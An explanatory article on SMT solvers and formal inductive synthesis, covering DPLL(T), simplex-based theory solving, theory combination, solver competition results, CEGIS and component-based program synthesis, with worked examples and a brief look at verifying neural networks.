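# SMT solving and formal inductive synthesis: use in system design and in verifying machine-learning systems

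## What are SMT solving and formal inductive synthesis?

An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where the theories cover the kinds of things the formula can describe, such as integers, real numbers, machine words, arrays and functions. Formal inductive synthesis is a way to construct something from examples, usually a short program, a controller or a missing step in a proof. A learning algorithm generalizes from the examples to a candidate, and a solver checks the candidate against a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what it must do. Engineers use both techniques to design and check computer chips, embedded software and control systems. Since about 2010, researchers have also applied solvers to trained neural networks, which nobody can check by reading them.

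### Verification and synthesis

In its textbook form, verification takes a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and a property the system should have (Φ), in the notation of *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012). The output is yes if S running in E satisfies Φ, and no otherwise. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also provide a proof with a yes.

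People often forget the environment, E. If S is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system around it; if S is a controller, E is a model of whatever it controls (both examples come from *Trustworthy AI* (2020)). A proof covers only the E that someone has modeled. According to Seshia, an engineer can spend several months modeling a relatively simple microcontroller well enough to verify the timing of its software, and a mistake in the model can hide bugs. In industrial practice, the specification Φ is also rarely complete and sometimes contradicts itself. A positive result from a verifier therefore means only that the model satisfies the specified properties under the assumptions made.

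Synthesis starts from E and Φ and looks for S. It can be seen as a game in which the environment picks the inputs and S is a strategy that satisfies Φ whatever the environment does. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealizable. Synthesis is generally harder than verification, which Seshia illustrates with circuits without memory. Checking whether two such circuits ever give different outputs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case, yet chip designers solve the problem routinely. Building such a circuit from a fixed stock of components belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still, because the question has an extra layer (is there a circuit such that, for every input, the output is right?). In 2012, this kind of synthesis was practical only in very limited settings.

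A synthesizer needs a verifier, at least to check what it has built. A verifier often needs a synthesizer too, because many proofs require first finding an auxiliary condition that is not in S, E or Φ. The worked example below is such a case.

A verifier is *sound* if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it reaches a definite answer on every instance of its class. A tool that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness more strictly, also requiring counterexamples to be genuine.

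### Satisfiability and validity

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. For example, if p, q and r are true/false variables, the formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is satisfiable because it is true when p is true, q is false and r is true. The formula "(p or q) and not p and not q" is unsatisfiable because the first part requires p or q to be true, while the other two parts require both to be false. The SAT problem is to decide whether a formula with true/false variables is satisfiable. SMT is the same problem for formulas that can also contain statements like x + 3y + z ≤ 10.

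Why "modulo theories"? Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a handbook chapter, explain it with the formula

x < y and not (x < y + 0).

A theory gives the symbols <, + and 0 their ordinary meaning, under which the formula is unsatisfiable. Pure logic gives these symbols no fixed meaning, so some unusual interpretation of them makes the formula true, but that interpretation is irrelevant to checking a program.

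The choice of theory can change the answer. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), begins with a puzzle in which Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will be twice as old as Alice is now. A solver returns 18 for Alice and 14 for Bob. If the 22 is changed to 20, the puzzle has no solution in the integers, but it has one in the real numbers, with Alice aged 16⅔.

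The same issue causes bugs in software. A third work titled *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, discusses a routine that searches a sorted array by repeatedly computing a midpoint from low + high. The midpoint is always in range over the mathematical integers, but a 32-bit machine integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1. When low and high are both 2³⁰, their sum wraps round to −2³¹ and the program reads outside the array. A solver that uses bit-vectors, which model machine words exactly, finds this counterexample. Microsoft connected the solver Z3 to one of its code-analysis tools and found several overflow bugs in its own code.

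A solver searches for solutions, but it can also prove that a property holds in every case. A formula F is valid if every assignment makes it true, which happens exactly when not-F is unsatisfiable (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). To prove that a property follows from a description of a system, engineers therefore give the solver the description together with the *negation* of the property. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists and the property is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", the values it found describe a violation. These tools appeal to engineers in large part because one query can produce either a proof or a counterexample.

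Whether the solver must eventually answer depends on the theory. David Hilbert asked in 1928 whether a machine could decide if a conclusion follows from given assumptions, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no procedure can do this for all of first-order logic. SMT solvers work on narrower problems, some of which are decidable. Linear inequalities over the reals have a decision procedure, and solvers can handle large formulas even though the problem is NP-complete. For polynomial inequalities, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Adding functions such as exp and cos makes the problem undecidable. Because of these limits, so much of the work on neural networks uses only linear arithmetic.

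### Deduction and learning from examples

An SMT solver reasons only by deduction, so if its premises are true, its conclusion is too. Induction, in the sense of learning from examples, goes from particular observations to a general rule, which may be wrong. Seshia's lecture series *Formal Inductive Synthesis* (2016) gives a small example. If the rule must be a straight line and the examples are the points (0, 42), (1, 43) and (2, 44), the answer is y = x + 42. If the last point is (2, 45) instead, no line fits. If the rule can be an inequality, both y − x ≥ 42 and y − x ≥ 0 fit all three points. The examples don't determine which is right, so choosing between them requires something else, such as a preference for simple rules or a restriction on the form a rule may take. In synthesis, such a restriction is called a structure hypothesis.

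*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, stresses that a program generalized from examples is only a hypothesis, unlike one built by deduction, which is correct by construction. Formal inductive synthesis starts with such a hypothesis and checks it deductively. Because the guarantee comes from this check, any method can be used to generate the hypothesis.

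Formal inductive synthesis differs from ordinary machine learning mainly in that its result must satisfy a formal specification exactly. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that machine learning usually has noisy data, no formal specification and a loss function to minimize, so some errors are tolerable. In formal synthesis, the learner also has an oracle, a component that answers its queries, and the designer of the synthesizer can design the oracle too. Oracles are rare in machine learning, and where one exists, the learner has to use it as given.

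### A worked example

Bradley's *Understanding IC3*, which explains an algorithm for checking hardware, includes a toy system that needs both tools. Two integers, x and y, start at 1. At every step they change simultaneously to x′ = x + y and y′ = y + x, where the prime marks the new value. The property Φ is that y ≥ 1 always.

The system actually runs through (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on, so Φ is plainly true. But the run never ends, and watching it for a while proves nothing about the rest. The standard way out is a proof by mathematical induction: show that y ≥ 1 holds at the start, then show that no step can break it. The start is trivial. For the step, the solver receives the negated claim

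y ≥ 1 and x′ = x + y and y′ = y + x and y′ < 1,

and it is satisfiable. Take x = −5 and y = 1; then y′ = −4.

This is not a counterexample to Φ, because the system never gets to x = −5. It is a counterexample to the *proof*. The formula contains y ≥ 1 and nothing at all about x, so the solver is free to choose an x that never occurs. The remedy is to prove more than was asked. Add the condition x ≥ 1, and the query becomes

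x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 and x′ = x + y and y′ = y + x and (x′ < 1 or y′ < 1).

Both new values equal x + y, which is at least 2, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The combined condition "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1" is true at the start and every step preserves it, so it is true always, and Φ follows. Such a condition is an inductive invariant. (The word "inductive" here refers to mathematical induction, which despite its name is a form of deduction. It has nothing to do with learning from examples.)

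Neither half of the invariant is preserved on its own. If we assume only x ≥ 1, then x = 1 and y = −5 lead to x′ = −4. Bradley uses the slightly weaker x ≥ 0, which also works with y ≥ 1. *Documentation.SBV.Examples.ProofTools.Strengthen*, Erkok's manual page for a programming library that calls SMT solvers, shows the output for that version. The solver returned the counterexample x = −1, y = 1 for y ≥ 1 alone, and x = 0, y = −1 for x ≥ 0 alone. The output for the two together was "Q.E.D."

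A person found the condition x ≥ 1 above by looking at the failure and seeing what was missing, which is manageable with two variables but impractical for a chip. Seshia turns the search into a synthesis problem, with a structure hypothesis that the missing condition has the form S ≥ 0, where S is an expression built from 0, 1, x and y by adding and subtracting. The learner starts with four examples. The condition must be true of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), which the system reaches, and false of (−5, 1), which made the proof fail. Suppose the learner's first guess is x ≥ −4. This fits all four examples, but the solver rejects it and returns the counterexample x = −1, y = 1, from which the next y is 0. With that state added to the examples, the learner might try x ≥ 0, which the solver accepts. It might also have tried x ≥ y, which works equally well. This back-and-forth between a learner and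 a verifier is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

### What a neural network computes

For a verifier, a neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. It consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and in many networks passes the sum through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to compute by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, three neurons computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and an output that adds the first two and subtracts the third. For inputs 3 and 5 the neurons give 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network always outputs the larger of its two inputs. Bollig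 then keeps the same layout but uses weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. The new network turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, so it seems to compute roughly the maximum, but one can no longer see how roughly, or for which inputs. Since a ReLU network contains only weighted sums and the two cases of each ReLU, one can translate it exactly into linear real arithmetic and put such questions to a solver.

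### History

The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as programs. In 1949 Turing published a proof that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. He reasoned through the routine one instruction at a time and combined the results, and Albarghouthi notes that program proofs still follow this pattern.

Automating such proofs took longer. In the handbook chapter, Barrett and colleagues trace the roots of SMT to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen, Robert Shostak, and Robert Boyer and J Moore built decision procedures for particular theories into program-proving tools. Synthesis developed alongside SMT. In 1980, Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger described how to extract a program from a proof that a suitable output exists (deductive synthesis). In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner addressed the synthesis of systems that must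 respond to their environment indefinitely (reactive synthesis).

Modern SMT dates from the late 1990s, when SAT solvers had become much faster and several groups independently began building solvers for richer theories on top of them. Better solvers made a different style of synthesis practical. In 2006, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues presented sketching, in which a programmer writes a program with holes and the tool fills them using the CEGIS loop.

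Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method for verifying a neural network around 2010. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) states the problem in what was by then its standard form: given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, find an input that, together with the network's output for it, satisfies the constraints, or show that none exists. Its method combines a SAT solver, which guides the search, with a solver for linear programs.

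## How does an SMT solver decide a formula?

Most SMT solvers share the design of that 2017 method for neural networks. A SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula, and one or more theory solvers handle the numbers, functions or arrays. A theory solver accepts only a conjunction, which is a list of constraints that must all hold together. One could rewrite any formula as a list of alternative conjunctions and try them one by one, but the number of alternatives often grows exponentially, as Barrett and colleagues point out in a survey of SMT for checking hardware and software models. Thirty independent two-way choices give about a billion alternatives, and the SAT solver is meant to avoid trying most of them.

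### Clause learning

A SAT solver works on a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. The standard algorithm, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), alternates between guessing a variable's value and deducing what follows. The deduction step, unit propagation, finds clauses in which every item but one is already false and makes the remaining item true.

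Suppose a large formula contains these three clauses:

(not p or q)
(not q or not r or s)
(not q or not r or not s)

The solver guesses that p is true, and the first clause forces q to be true. It guesses a value for an unrelated variable u, then guesses that r is true. The second clause now forces s to be true, and the third forces it to be false.

A simple search would flip r and continue, then reach the same conflict later with another value of u. CDCL instead finds the cause of the conflict. Either value of s satisfies only one of the last two clauses, so something else in the other clause must be true. This gives a new clause, (not q or not r), which follows from the formula and contains neither p nor u. The solver adds it to the list and returns to the point just after it set q, undoing the guess about u. The new clause then forces r to be false. If a conflict occurs when no guess is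 left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

### The DPLL(T) loop

DPLL(T) is the usual way of attaching a theory solver to this search. DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the ancestor of CDCL around 1960, and T stands for the theory. The University of Washington course page *DPLL(T)* describes the simplest version. The solver first replaces every constraint in the formula with a fresh true/false variable, leaving only the logical skeleton. Any solution of the formula also satisfies the skeleton, so if the skeleton is unsatisfiable, the formula is too. But a skeleton can be satisfiable when the formula isn't. For example, "x = 1 and x = 2" has no solution, but its skeleton, "p and q", is easy to satisfy. So whenever the SAT solver finds a solution of the skeleton, the theory solver has to check whether the corresponding constraints can hold together. If they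 can't, the theory solver returns the refutation to the SAT solver as a new clause.

Take the formula

(x ≥ 3 or y ≥ 4) and x + y ≤ 2 and x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

over the real numbers. Write A for x ≥ 3, B for y ≥ 4, C for x + y ≤ 2, D for x ≥ 0 and E for y ≥ 0. The skeleton is (A or B) and C and D and E.

1. C, D and E stand alone, so they must be true. Suppose the SAT solver guesses that A and B are true as well. The theory solver receives all five constraints and refutes them, because x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 0 give x + y ≥ 3, against x + y ≤ 2. Only A, C and E took part in this, so the learned clause is **(not A or not C or not E)**.
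2. C and E are true, so the new clause forces A to be false, and then (A or B) forces B to be true. The theory solver now receives x < 3, y ≥ 4 and the three fixed constraints. This time y ≥ 4 and x ≥ 0 give x + y ≥ 4, and the learned clause is **(not B or not C or not D)**.
3. That clause forces B to be false. A is already false, so (A or B) fails. The solver has no guess left to undo and answers "unsatisfiable".

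The size of a learned clause matters a great deal because a shorter clause excludes more assignments. If the theory solver had rejected the first assignment as a whole, the clause would have excluded only that assignment, and the loop would have needed three refutations instead of two. The saving is small here but can be much larger with more variables. The course page calculates that, with 100 variables, a clause containing all of them excludes one assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰, while a clause containing three excludes 2⁹⁷. Finding the smallest set of conflicting literals takes a lot of computation, so solvers use a reasonably small one.

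The loop must end because there are finitely many assignments and each refutation removes at least one. Real solvers also call the theory solver on partial assignments, and it can return consequences as well as refutations. In the example, C and E imply x ≤ 2, which makes A false, and C and D imply y ≤ 2, which makes B false. A solver that draws these conclusions refutes the formula without guessing.

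### Simplex with bounds on the variables

It is easy to see that x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2 cannot all be true. To check thousands of such constraints, solvers use a version of the simplex method that Bruno Dutertre and Leonardo de Moura published in 2006. Ordinary simplex looks for the best point that satisfies a set of linear constraints, while this version looks for any point that satisfies them.

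The solver begins by giving every sum its own name, here s = x + y. This equation always holds, and every other constraint becomes a bound on a single variable: x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0, s ≤ 2. The solver keeps a current value for each variable. It sets x and y directly, always within their bounds, and computes s from them, so only s can be out of bounds.

The solver starts with x, y and s at 0. To satisfy x ≥ 3, it raises x to 3, which makes s 3, above its limit of 2. To lower s, it must lower x or y, but both are already at their lower bounds, so the constraints are contradictory. The solver needs no extra work to find the explanation, which consists of the bound that s violates and the two bounds that prevent a repair. These are the three constraints in the first learned clause above.

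If y could go as low as −5, the solver would swap the roles of s and y, an operation called a pivot. It would rewrite the equation as y = s − x, set s to 2, and compute y = −1. Every bound would then hold, so the constraints would be satisfiable. With many equations, repairing one variable can push another out of bounds, so the solver continues until every bound holds or it finds a variable it can't repair. With a careless choice of pivots, it could repeat the same ones forever. Bland's rule prevents this by always picking the lowest-numbered eligible variable.

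Janota and Jakubův (2026), in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, explain that this method suits the DPLL(T) loop well because, when the SAT solver takes back a guess, the theory solver only has to restore earlier values and needs no new pivots. They add that a correct solver must treat a strict inequality such as x < 3 as x ≤ 3 − δ, where δ is a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive amount. It must also calculate with exact fractions of any length, because a rounding error could make it "prove" something false. Several solvers for neural networks extend this procedure with a rule for ReLU.

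Integer variables need one more step. For the version of the Alice and Bob puzzle that has no integer solution, simplex first returns 16⅔ for Alice. Because this is not an integer, the solver gives the SAT solver the clause (Alice ≤ 16 or Alice ≥ 17), which every integer satisfies. Simplex then finds that neither case has a solution.

### Combining theories

Many formulas about programs mix arithmetic with functions whose definition is irrelevant or unknown. The solver treats such a function f as *uninterpreted*, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The theory solver for these functions uses congruence closure. It groups terms that must be equal, merges the groups of f(a) and f(b) whenever a and b are in the same group, and reports a conflict if the formula requires two terms in the same group to differ.

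Treating functions as unknown is useful even when they all have definitions. Barrett and colleagues give the constraints a·(f(b) + f(c)) = d, b·(f(a) + f(c)) ≠ d and a = b. If the solver treats + and · as unknown functions, like f, congruence closure quickly finds the contradiction without reasoning about multiplication.

Now take f(x) ≠ f(y), x ≤ y and y ≤ x. The function solver has no objection to f(x) ≠ f(y), and the arithmetic solver has none to the two inequalities, yet the three together are impossible. Nelson and Oppen showed how to detect this without merging the two solvers. Each solver gets its own constraints, and they exchange equalities between the variables they share:

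1. The arithmetic solver derives x = y from x ≤ y and y ≤ x.
2. It passes x = y to the function solver.
3. The function solver derives f(x) = f(y), which contradicts f(x) ≠ f(y).

If a term mixes the theories, as f(x + 1) does, the solver first introduces a new variable z with z = x + 1 and writes f(z) instead.

A refutation found this way is always correct. If the solvers find no contradiction, a solution is guaranteed to exist under four conditions. The constraints must be free of quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), each theory must have a solver that decides conjunctions of its own constraints, the theories must share no symbols except equality, and each theory must be *stably infinite*, which means that any satisfiable set of its constraints also has a solution in an infinite domain. Without the last condition, the solvers can miss a contradiction. For example, one theory might allow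 only two values in total, while the constraints on the function side need f(a), f(b) and f(c) to be three different values. Each solver finds a solution by itself, but no single domain satisfies both sets of constraints.

Passing single equalities back and forth is enough only if the theories are also *convex*. In a convex theory, constraints that imply "x = y or x = z" always imply at least one of the two equalities. Linear arithmetic is convex over the reals but not over the integers. If x is an integer with 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, y = 1 and z = 2, then x equals y or z, but the constraints don't determine which. If the formula also contains f(x) ≠ f(y) and f(x) ≠ f(z), it is contradictory, but neither solver has an equality to pass on. For non-convex theories, the solvers must also exchange such "or" statements or try the cases in turn.

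Z3 and cvc5, two widely used general-purpose solvers, let the SAT solver decide which shared variables are equal. According to the University of Washington page, they use delayed theory combination or a close variant of it. Each possible equality between shared variables becomes another true/false variable, so the SAT solver can guess it, propagate it and learn clauses about it. Combination works well in practice, at least for convex theories. *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), a results page from the yearly SMT solver competition SMT-COMP, shows that the solver Yices solved 539 of 541 quantifier-free problems with uninterpreted functions and linear real arithmetic.

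### Translating everything to SAT

DPLL(T) is called *lazy* because it gives the SAT solver facts about the theory only as they are needed. An *eager* solver first translates the whole formula into one that uses only true/false variables, then runs an ordinary SAT solver once.

For machine words, the translation is called bit-blasting. A 32-bit word becomes 32 true/false variables. To add the words a and b, the solver writes the school method of addition as clauses. The result has a 1 in a given position if an odd number of the two digits and the incoming carry are 1, and the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The solver drops the last carry, as the machine does, so it can find the overflow bug in the previous section's array search. Multiplication needs many more clauses, because the full product of two 32-bit words involves 1,024 products of single bits, which the solver must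 then add up.

Eager translation also works for formulas that don't involve machine words. If a formula only compares n variables for equality and has a solution, it has one that uses only the values 1 to n, so a few bits per variable are enough. Barrett and colleagues say the approach is attractive because the SAT solver has all the theory's constraints from the start, and because any SAT solver will do. The drawback is that the translated formula can be large.

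The eager approach has done very well on bit-level problems. Bitwuzla, which bit-blasts words and handles arrays lazily, solved 7,555 of 7,574 problems in SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_ABV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) (ABV stands for arrays and bit-vectors). It also came first on floating-point numbers, solving 1,751 of 1,849 problems in SMT-COMP's *FPArith (Single Query Track)* (2025). Progress in SAT solving carries over directly to this approach. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, describes how the group joined Bitwuzla to Mallob, its system for spreading a SAT search over many processors. The combination won the quantifier-free bit-vector category of the 2026 competition's 64-core track by a wide margin.

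### Which theories are decidable, and at what cost

The table gives the cost of deciding a conjunction of constraints without quantifiers.

| Theory | Example of a constraint | Cost of deciding a conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Equality with uninterpreted functions | f(x) ≠ f(y) | polynomial time |
| Linear arithmetic over the reals | x + 3y ≤ 10 | polynomial time |
| Linear arithmetic over the integers | x + 3y ≤ 10, x and y whole | NP-complete |
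| Arrays | cell i holds 5 after a write to cell j | NP-complete |
| Bit-vectors of fixed width | a + b < a, with wrap-around | decidable, by translation to SAT |
| Nonlinear arithmetic over the reals | x·y ≥ 1 | decidable, doubly exponential time |
| Nonlinear arithmetic over the integers | x² − 2y² = 1 | undecidable |

Once a formula contains "or", even the theories in the first two rows become NP-complete, because the formula then includes a SAT problem. Worst-case complexity is also a poor guide to actual speed. Linear constraints over the reals have a polynomial-time algorithm, but Barrett and colleagues note that simplex, which can take exponential time, is often faster.

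The guarantee begins to weaken with nonlinear arithmetic. One common technique replaces each product x·y with a new variable z and solves the resulting linear problem. If z does not equal x·y in the solution, the solver adds a fact about multiplication that excludes that solution, and tries again. For the constraint x·x < 0, the linear problem is just z < 0. The solver might propose x = 0 and z = −1, add the fact that squares are never negative, and get a refutation. The method is sound, because every added fact is true of multiplication, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" is still a proof. But it is no longer complete, because the solver may go on adding facts forever, or stop and answer "unknown". Complete methods exist over the reals, but they often take too much computation to be practical. In SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), the winner, Yices, solved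 450 of 631 problems and cvc5 solved 381, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem.

Quantifiers have a similar effect. Suppose a formula contains "for all z, f(z) ≥ z" and also f(7) < 5. The solver can't try every z, so it picks values from the terms that already occur in the formula. Setting z = 7 gives f(7) ≥ 7, which contradicts f(7) < 5. Any contradiction found this way proves the formula unsatisfiable. If the solver finds none, it may just not have tried the right value yet, so in general it can't answer "satisfiable". Some theories remain decidable with quantifiers, including linear arithmetic by itself and bit-vectors, which have finitely many values. But program verification routinely needs quantifiers together with linear integer arithmetic and uninterpreted functions, and that combination is undecidable.

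Competition results are consistent with this. In SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025), cvc5 solved 952 of 1,040 problems on quantified bit-vectors. In SMT-COMP's *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), where problems mix quantifiers, functions and nonlinear arithmetic, cvc5 won by solving 6,722 of 10,232, and only 712 of its answers were "satisfiable". Part of that imbalance probably comes from the choice of problems, since the expected answer to a verification problem is normally "unsatisfiable".

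### The common language and the competition

Nearly all solvers read the same input language, SMT-LIB. In it, the worked example looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (or (>= x 3) (>= y 4)))
(assert (<= (+ x y) 2))
(assert (>= x 0))
(assert (>= y 0))
(check-sat)
```

The first line specifies quantifier-free (QF) linear real arithmetic (LRA), and a solver should answer `unsat`. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) lists two main additions in version 2.7, the current version of the language. Users can now declare functions that work for any type of data, and they can store functions as values or pass them to other functions. Version 3, which is in preparation, will use a richer logic in which types can depend on values.

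SMT-LIB is also the name of a large collection of test problems, which SMT-COMP has used since 2005 (*Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, 2026). Most of the competition consists of single formulas. Separate tracks test sequences of related queries, the solutions that solvers return, the contradictory subsets of constraints they extract, and parallel solving. In *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) report that the 2025 edition used almost ten years of processor time, so they cut the number of problems for 2026. They also tightened the rules for entries that modify someone else's solver, which can now win only if they improve on the original by at least 10% on a score that combines speed and problems solved.

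No solver is best at everything. Bitwuzla leads on bits and floating-point numbers, and cvc5 leads on most problems with quantifiers. Yices and OpenSMT solve nearly all problems in quantifier-free equality and linear real arithmetic. In SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), Yices solved all 3,821 problems and OpenSMT solved all but one. In 2026, OpenSMT won the single-query competition for linear real arithmetic, the logic used in the worked example.

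Z3 does especially well in program verification. *Sundance* (2026), a paper on a new solver, compares several solvers on queries from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Z3 solved 99.8% of them within a minute, while cvc5 solved 88.4% of one set and 95.3% of another. The paper credits Z3's methods for choosing values for quantified variables, but it notes that the comparison favors Z3 because every query came from a project already verified with Z3. The developers would have rewritten any query that Z3 couldn't solve.

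A solver's settings can matter as much as its algorithms. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), new settings raised the number of problems cvc5 solved within 24 seconds from 15,231 to 16,583, out of 19,094 in the 2026 selection. But on problems not used in the tuning, the gain was only 363, and performance on nonlinear real arithmetic got worse.

Language models can now write competitive solvers too. Janota and Jakubův had coding agents build one, called primo, from the published literature in about a month. The agents had human guidance and were not allowed to read other solvers' code. A tuned primo solved 504 of the 519 linear real arithmetic problems from the 2026 competition, against 502 for OpenSMT and 495 for Yices. Its lead was wider on a larger set of problems with a 30-second limit, but most of the gain from tuning there came from a single family of problems,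 and OpenSMT still solved more of the unsatisfiable problems. The agents tested primo on many random formulas throughout development, but these tests missed some bugs. Test generators written for particular kinds of formula later exposed several of them.

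## How can a program be learned from examples and still be proved correct?

Most queries in the previous section had one layer: do any values make this formula true? Synthesis adds a second layer. It asks whether

there is a program p such that, for all inputs x, Φ(p, x),

where Φ(p, x) means that the output of p on x meets the specification. The "for all" is a quantifier, and quantifiers often force a solver to answer "unknown". CEGIS, the exchange between learner and verifier from the first section, splits the question into two easier ones that contain no quantifiers.

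### The CEGIS loop

CEGIS keeps a finite list of example inputs and alternates between two solver calls:

1. The learner looks for a p that satisfies Φ on every input in the list. The inputs are known numbers, so p is the only unknown.
2. The verifier takes that p as fixed and looks for an input x on which Φ(p, x) is false. Now x is the only unknown.

If the verifier finds such an x, the loop adds it to the list and goes back to the first call. If the verifier proves that no such x exists, p is correct on all inputs and the loop ends. The loop also ends if the solver proves in the first call that no p fits the listed inputs, because then no p can fit all inputs and the problem has no solution of the assumed form.

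Take 4-bit numbers, and let the unknown "program" be a single constant c with

(x AND c) = x mod 8,

where AND compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have one.

1. The list is empty, so any c will do. Suppose the learner proposes c = 0. Then x AND c is always 0, and the verifier returns x = 7, for which the result should be 7.
2. The learner must now satisfy (7 AND c) = 7. In binary, 7 is 0111, so the last three bits of c have to be 1, which leaves 7 and 15. Suppose it proposes 15. This mask changes nothing, and the verifier returns x = 8, for which the result should be 0.
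3. The new condition (8 AND c) = 0 forces the first bit of c to be 0, so c = 7. The verifier looks for an x with (x AND 7) ≠ x mod 8 and answers "unsatisfiable". This proves c = 7 for all 16 inputs, although the learner saw only two of them.

Every counterexample here determines at least one more bit of c. With 32-bit words there are four billion candidates and as many inputs, but the loop would still need at most 32 counterexamples. The loop can show just as quickly that a problem has no solution. If the right-hand side were x mod 5, the input 4 would require the third bit of c from the right to be 1, and the input 5 would require it to be 0, so two examples prove that no mask works.

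*Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011) used this loop because the solvers of the time could not handle the two-layer formula effectively as it stood. The loop calls a verifier in every round, so, as Seshia notes, it works best where verification is much easier than synthesis. Solving the same problem on words with fewer bits first can make the rounds faster. The blog post *Synthesizing Constants*, which discusses the program optimizer Souper, suggests this because two or three bits often capture the essence of a computation. A constant found that way still needs a check at full width.

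### Programs built from components

Solvers are built to find numbers, like the unknown in the example, so one has to describe a program with numbers before a solver can find it.

Consider the task of clearing the rightmost run of ones in a word, so that 10110 becomes 10000. The obvious program walks along the bits from the right in a loop. Seshia's lectures show a version with four operations and no loop:

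```
t1 = x - 1
t2 = x OR t1
t3 = t2 + 1
return t3 AND x
```

Few programmers would come up with this method. For x = 10110, t1 is 10101 and t2 is 10111, because the OR fills the zeros to the right of the run with ones. Adding 1 carries through the whole run and gives 11000, and the final AND removes the extra 1 that the carry produced.

In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) showed how a solver can find such programs. The user supplies a library of components, and the solver finds a way to connect them. For this task, a library with "subtract 1", "add 1", OR and AND is enough. The solver must choose the order of the components and which values each one receives, as the course slides by Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye explain.

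Gulwani and colleagues encode both choices as line numbers. Each component has a variable for its own line, and each of its inputs has a variable for the line that supplies the value, with line 0 for the program's own input. To exclude invalid programs, no two components may share a line, and every value must come from an earlier line. The trick above needs ten variables, four for the components and six for their inputs. In the solution, OR is on line 2 and takes its inputs from lines 0 and 1.

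One component that takes a single input and one that takes two can form six possible programs. The four-component library can form 3,360. The number of programs grows exponentially with the size of the library, but the number of variables grows only linearly and the size of the formula only quadratically. The solver uses clause learning to search the possible programs instead of listing them.

The specification can be a slow but obviously correct program, which is usually easy to write. Gulwani and colleagues tested their tool, Brahma, on 25 problems, most of them bit tricks, and it solved the ones taken from a classic book in between 1 second and 46 minutes each. The longest programs had 10 to 20 lines and were found among about ten trillion candidates. With a one-hour limit, the sketching tool Sketch ran out of time on 9 of the 25 problems, and AHA, which enumerates programs one by one,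 ran out on 12. The comparison somewhat favors Brahma, because Sketch solves a more general problem and Brahma's user has to say in advance roughly how often the program will need each component.

Such programs can also be safer than those a programmer would write. Computing an average as (x + y)/2 can overflow, as in the array search described earlier. Gulwani and colleagues give the alternative (x OR y) − ((x XOR y) >> 1), which rounds up and never overflows. XOR marks the bits where x and y differ, and >> 1 halves a number.

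### Distinguishing inputs

CEGIS needs a specification that a solver can process, and sometimes nobody has one. A malware analyst, for example, has only the malicious program, which its author has deliberately made hard to follow. The analyst could in principle translate the program into a formula, but the formula would be large and complex. Running the program is easy, so Jha and colleagues treat it as a black box that returns an output for any input, and use the solver to choose informative inputs.

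In each round, the solver looks for two programs that fit all the examples so far and for a *distinguishing input*, on which their outputs differ. The black box supplies the correct output for that input, which rules out at least one of the two programs. When no such pair exists, the remaining program is the answer.

The library with just "subtract 1" and AND is small enough to work through by hand. Its six programs compute only three functions: x − 1, x itself, and x AND (x − 1), which clears the rightmost 1. Suppose the black box computes the third.

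1. The first input, chosen at random, is 0001. The black box returns 0000, which rules out x itself.
2. The other two functions both fit, and the solver finds that they differ on 0100. The black box returns 0000. This rules out x − 1, which would give 0011.
3. The solver looks for another function that fits both examples and finds none. The answer is x AND (x − 1).

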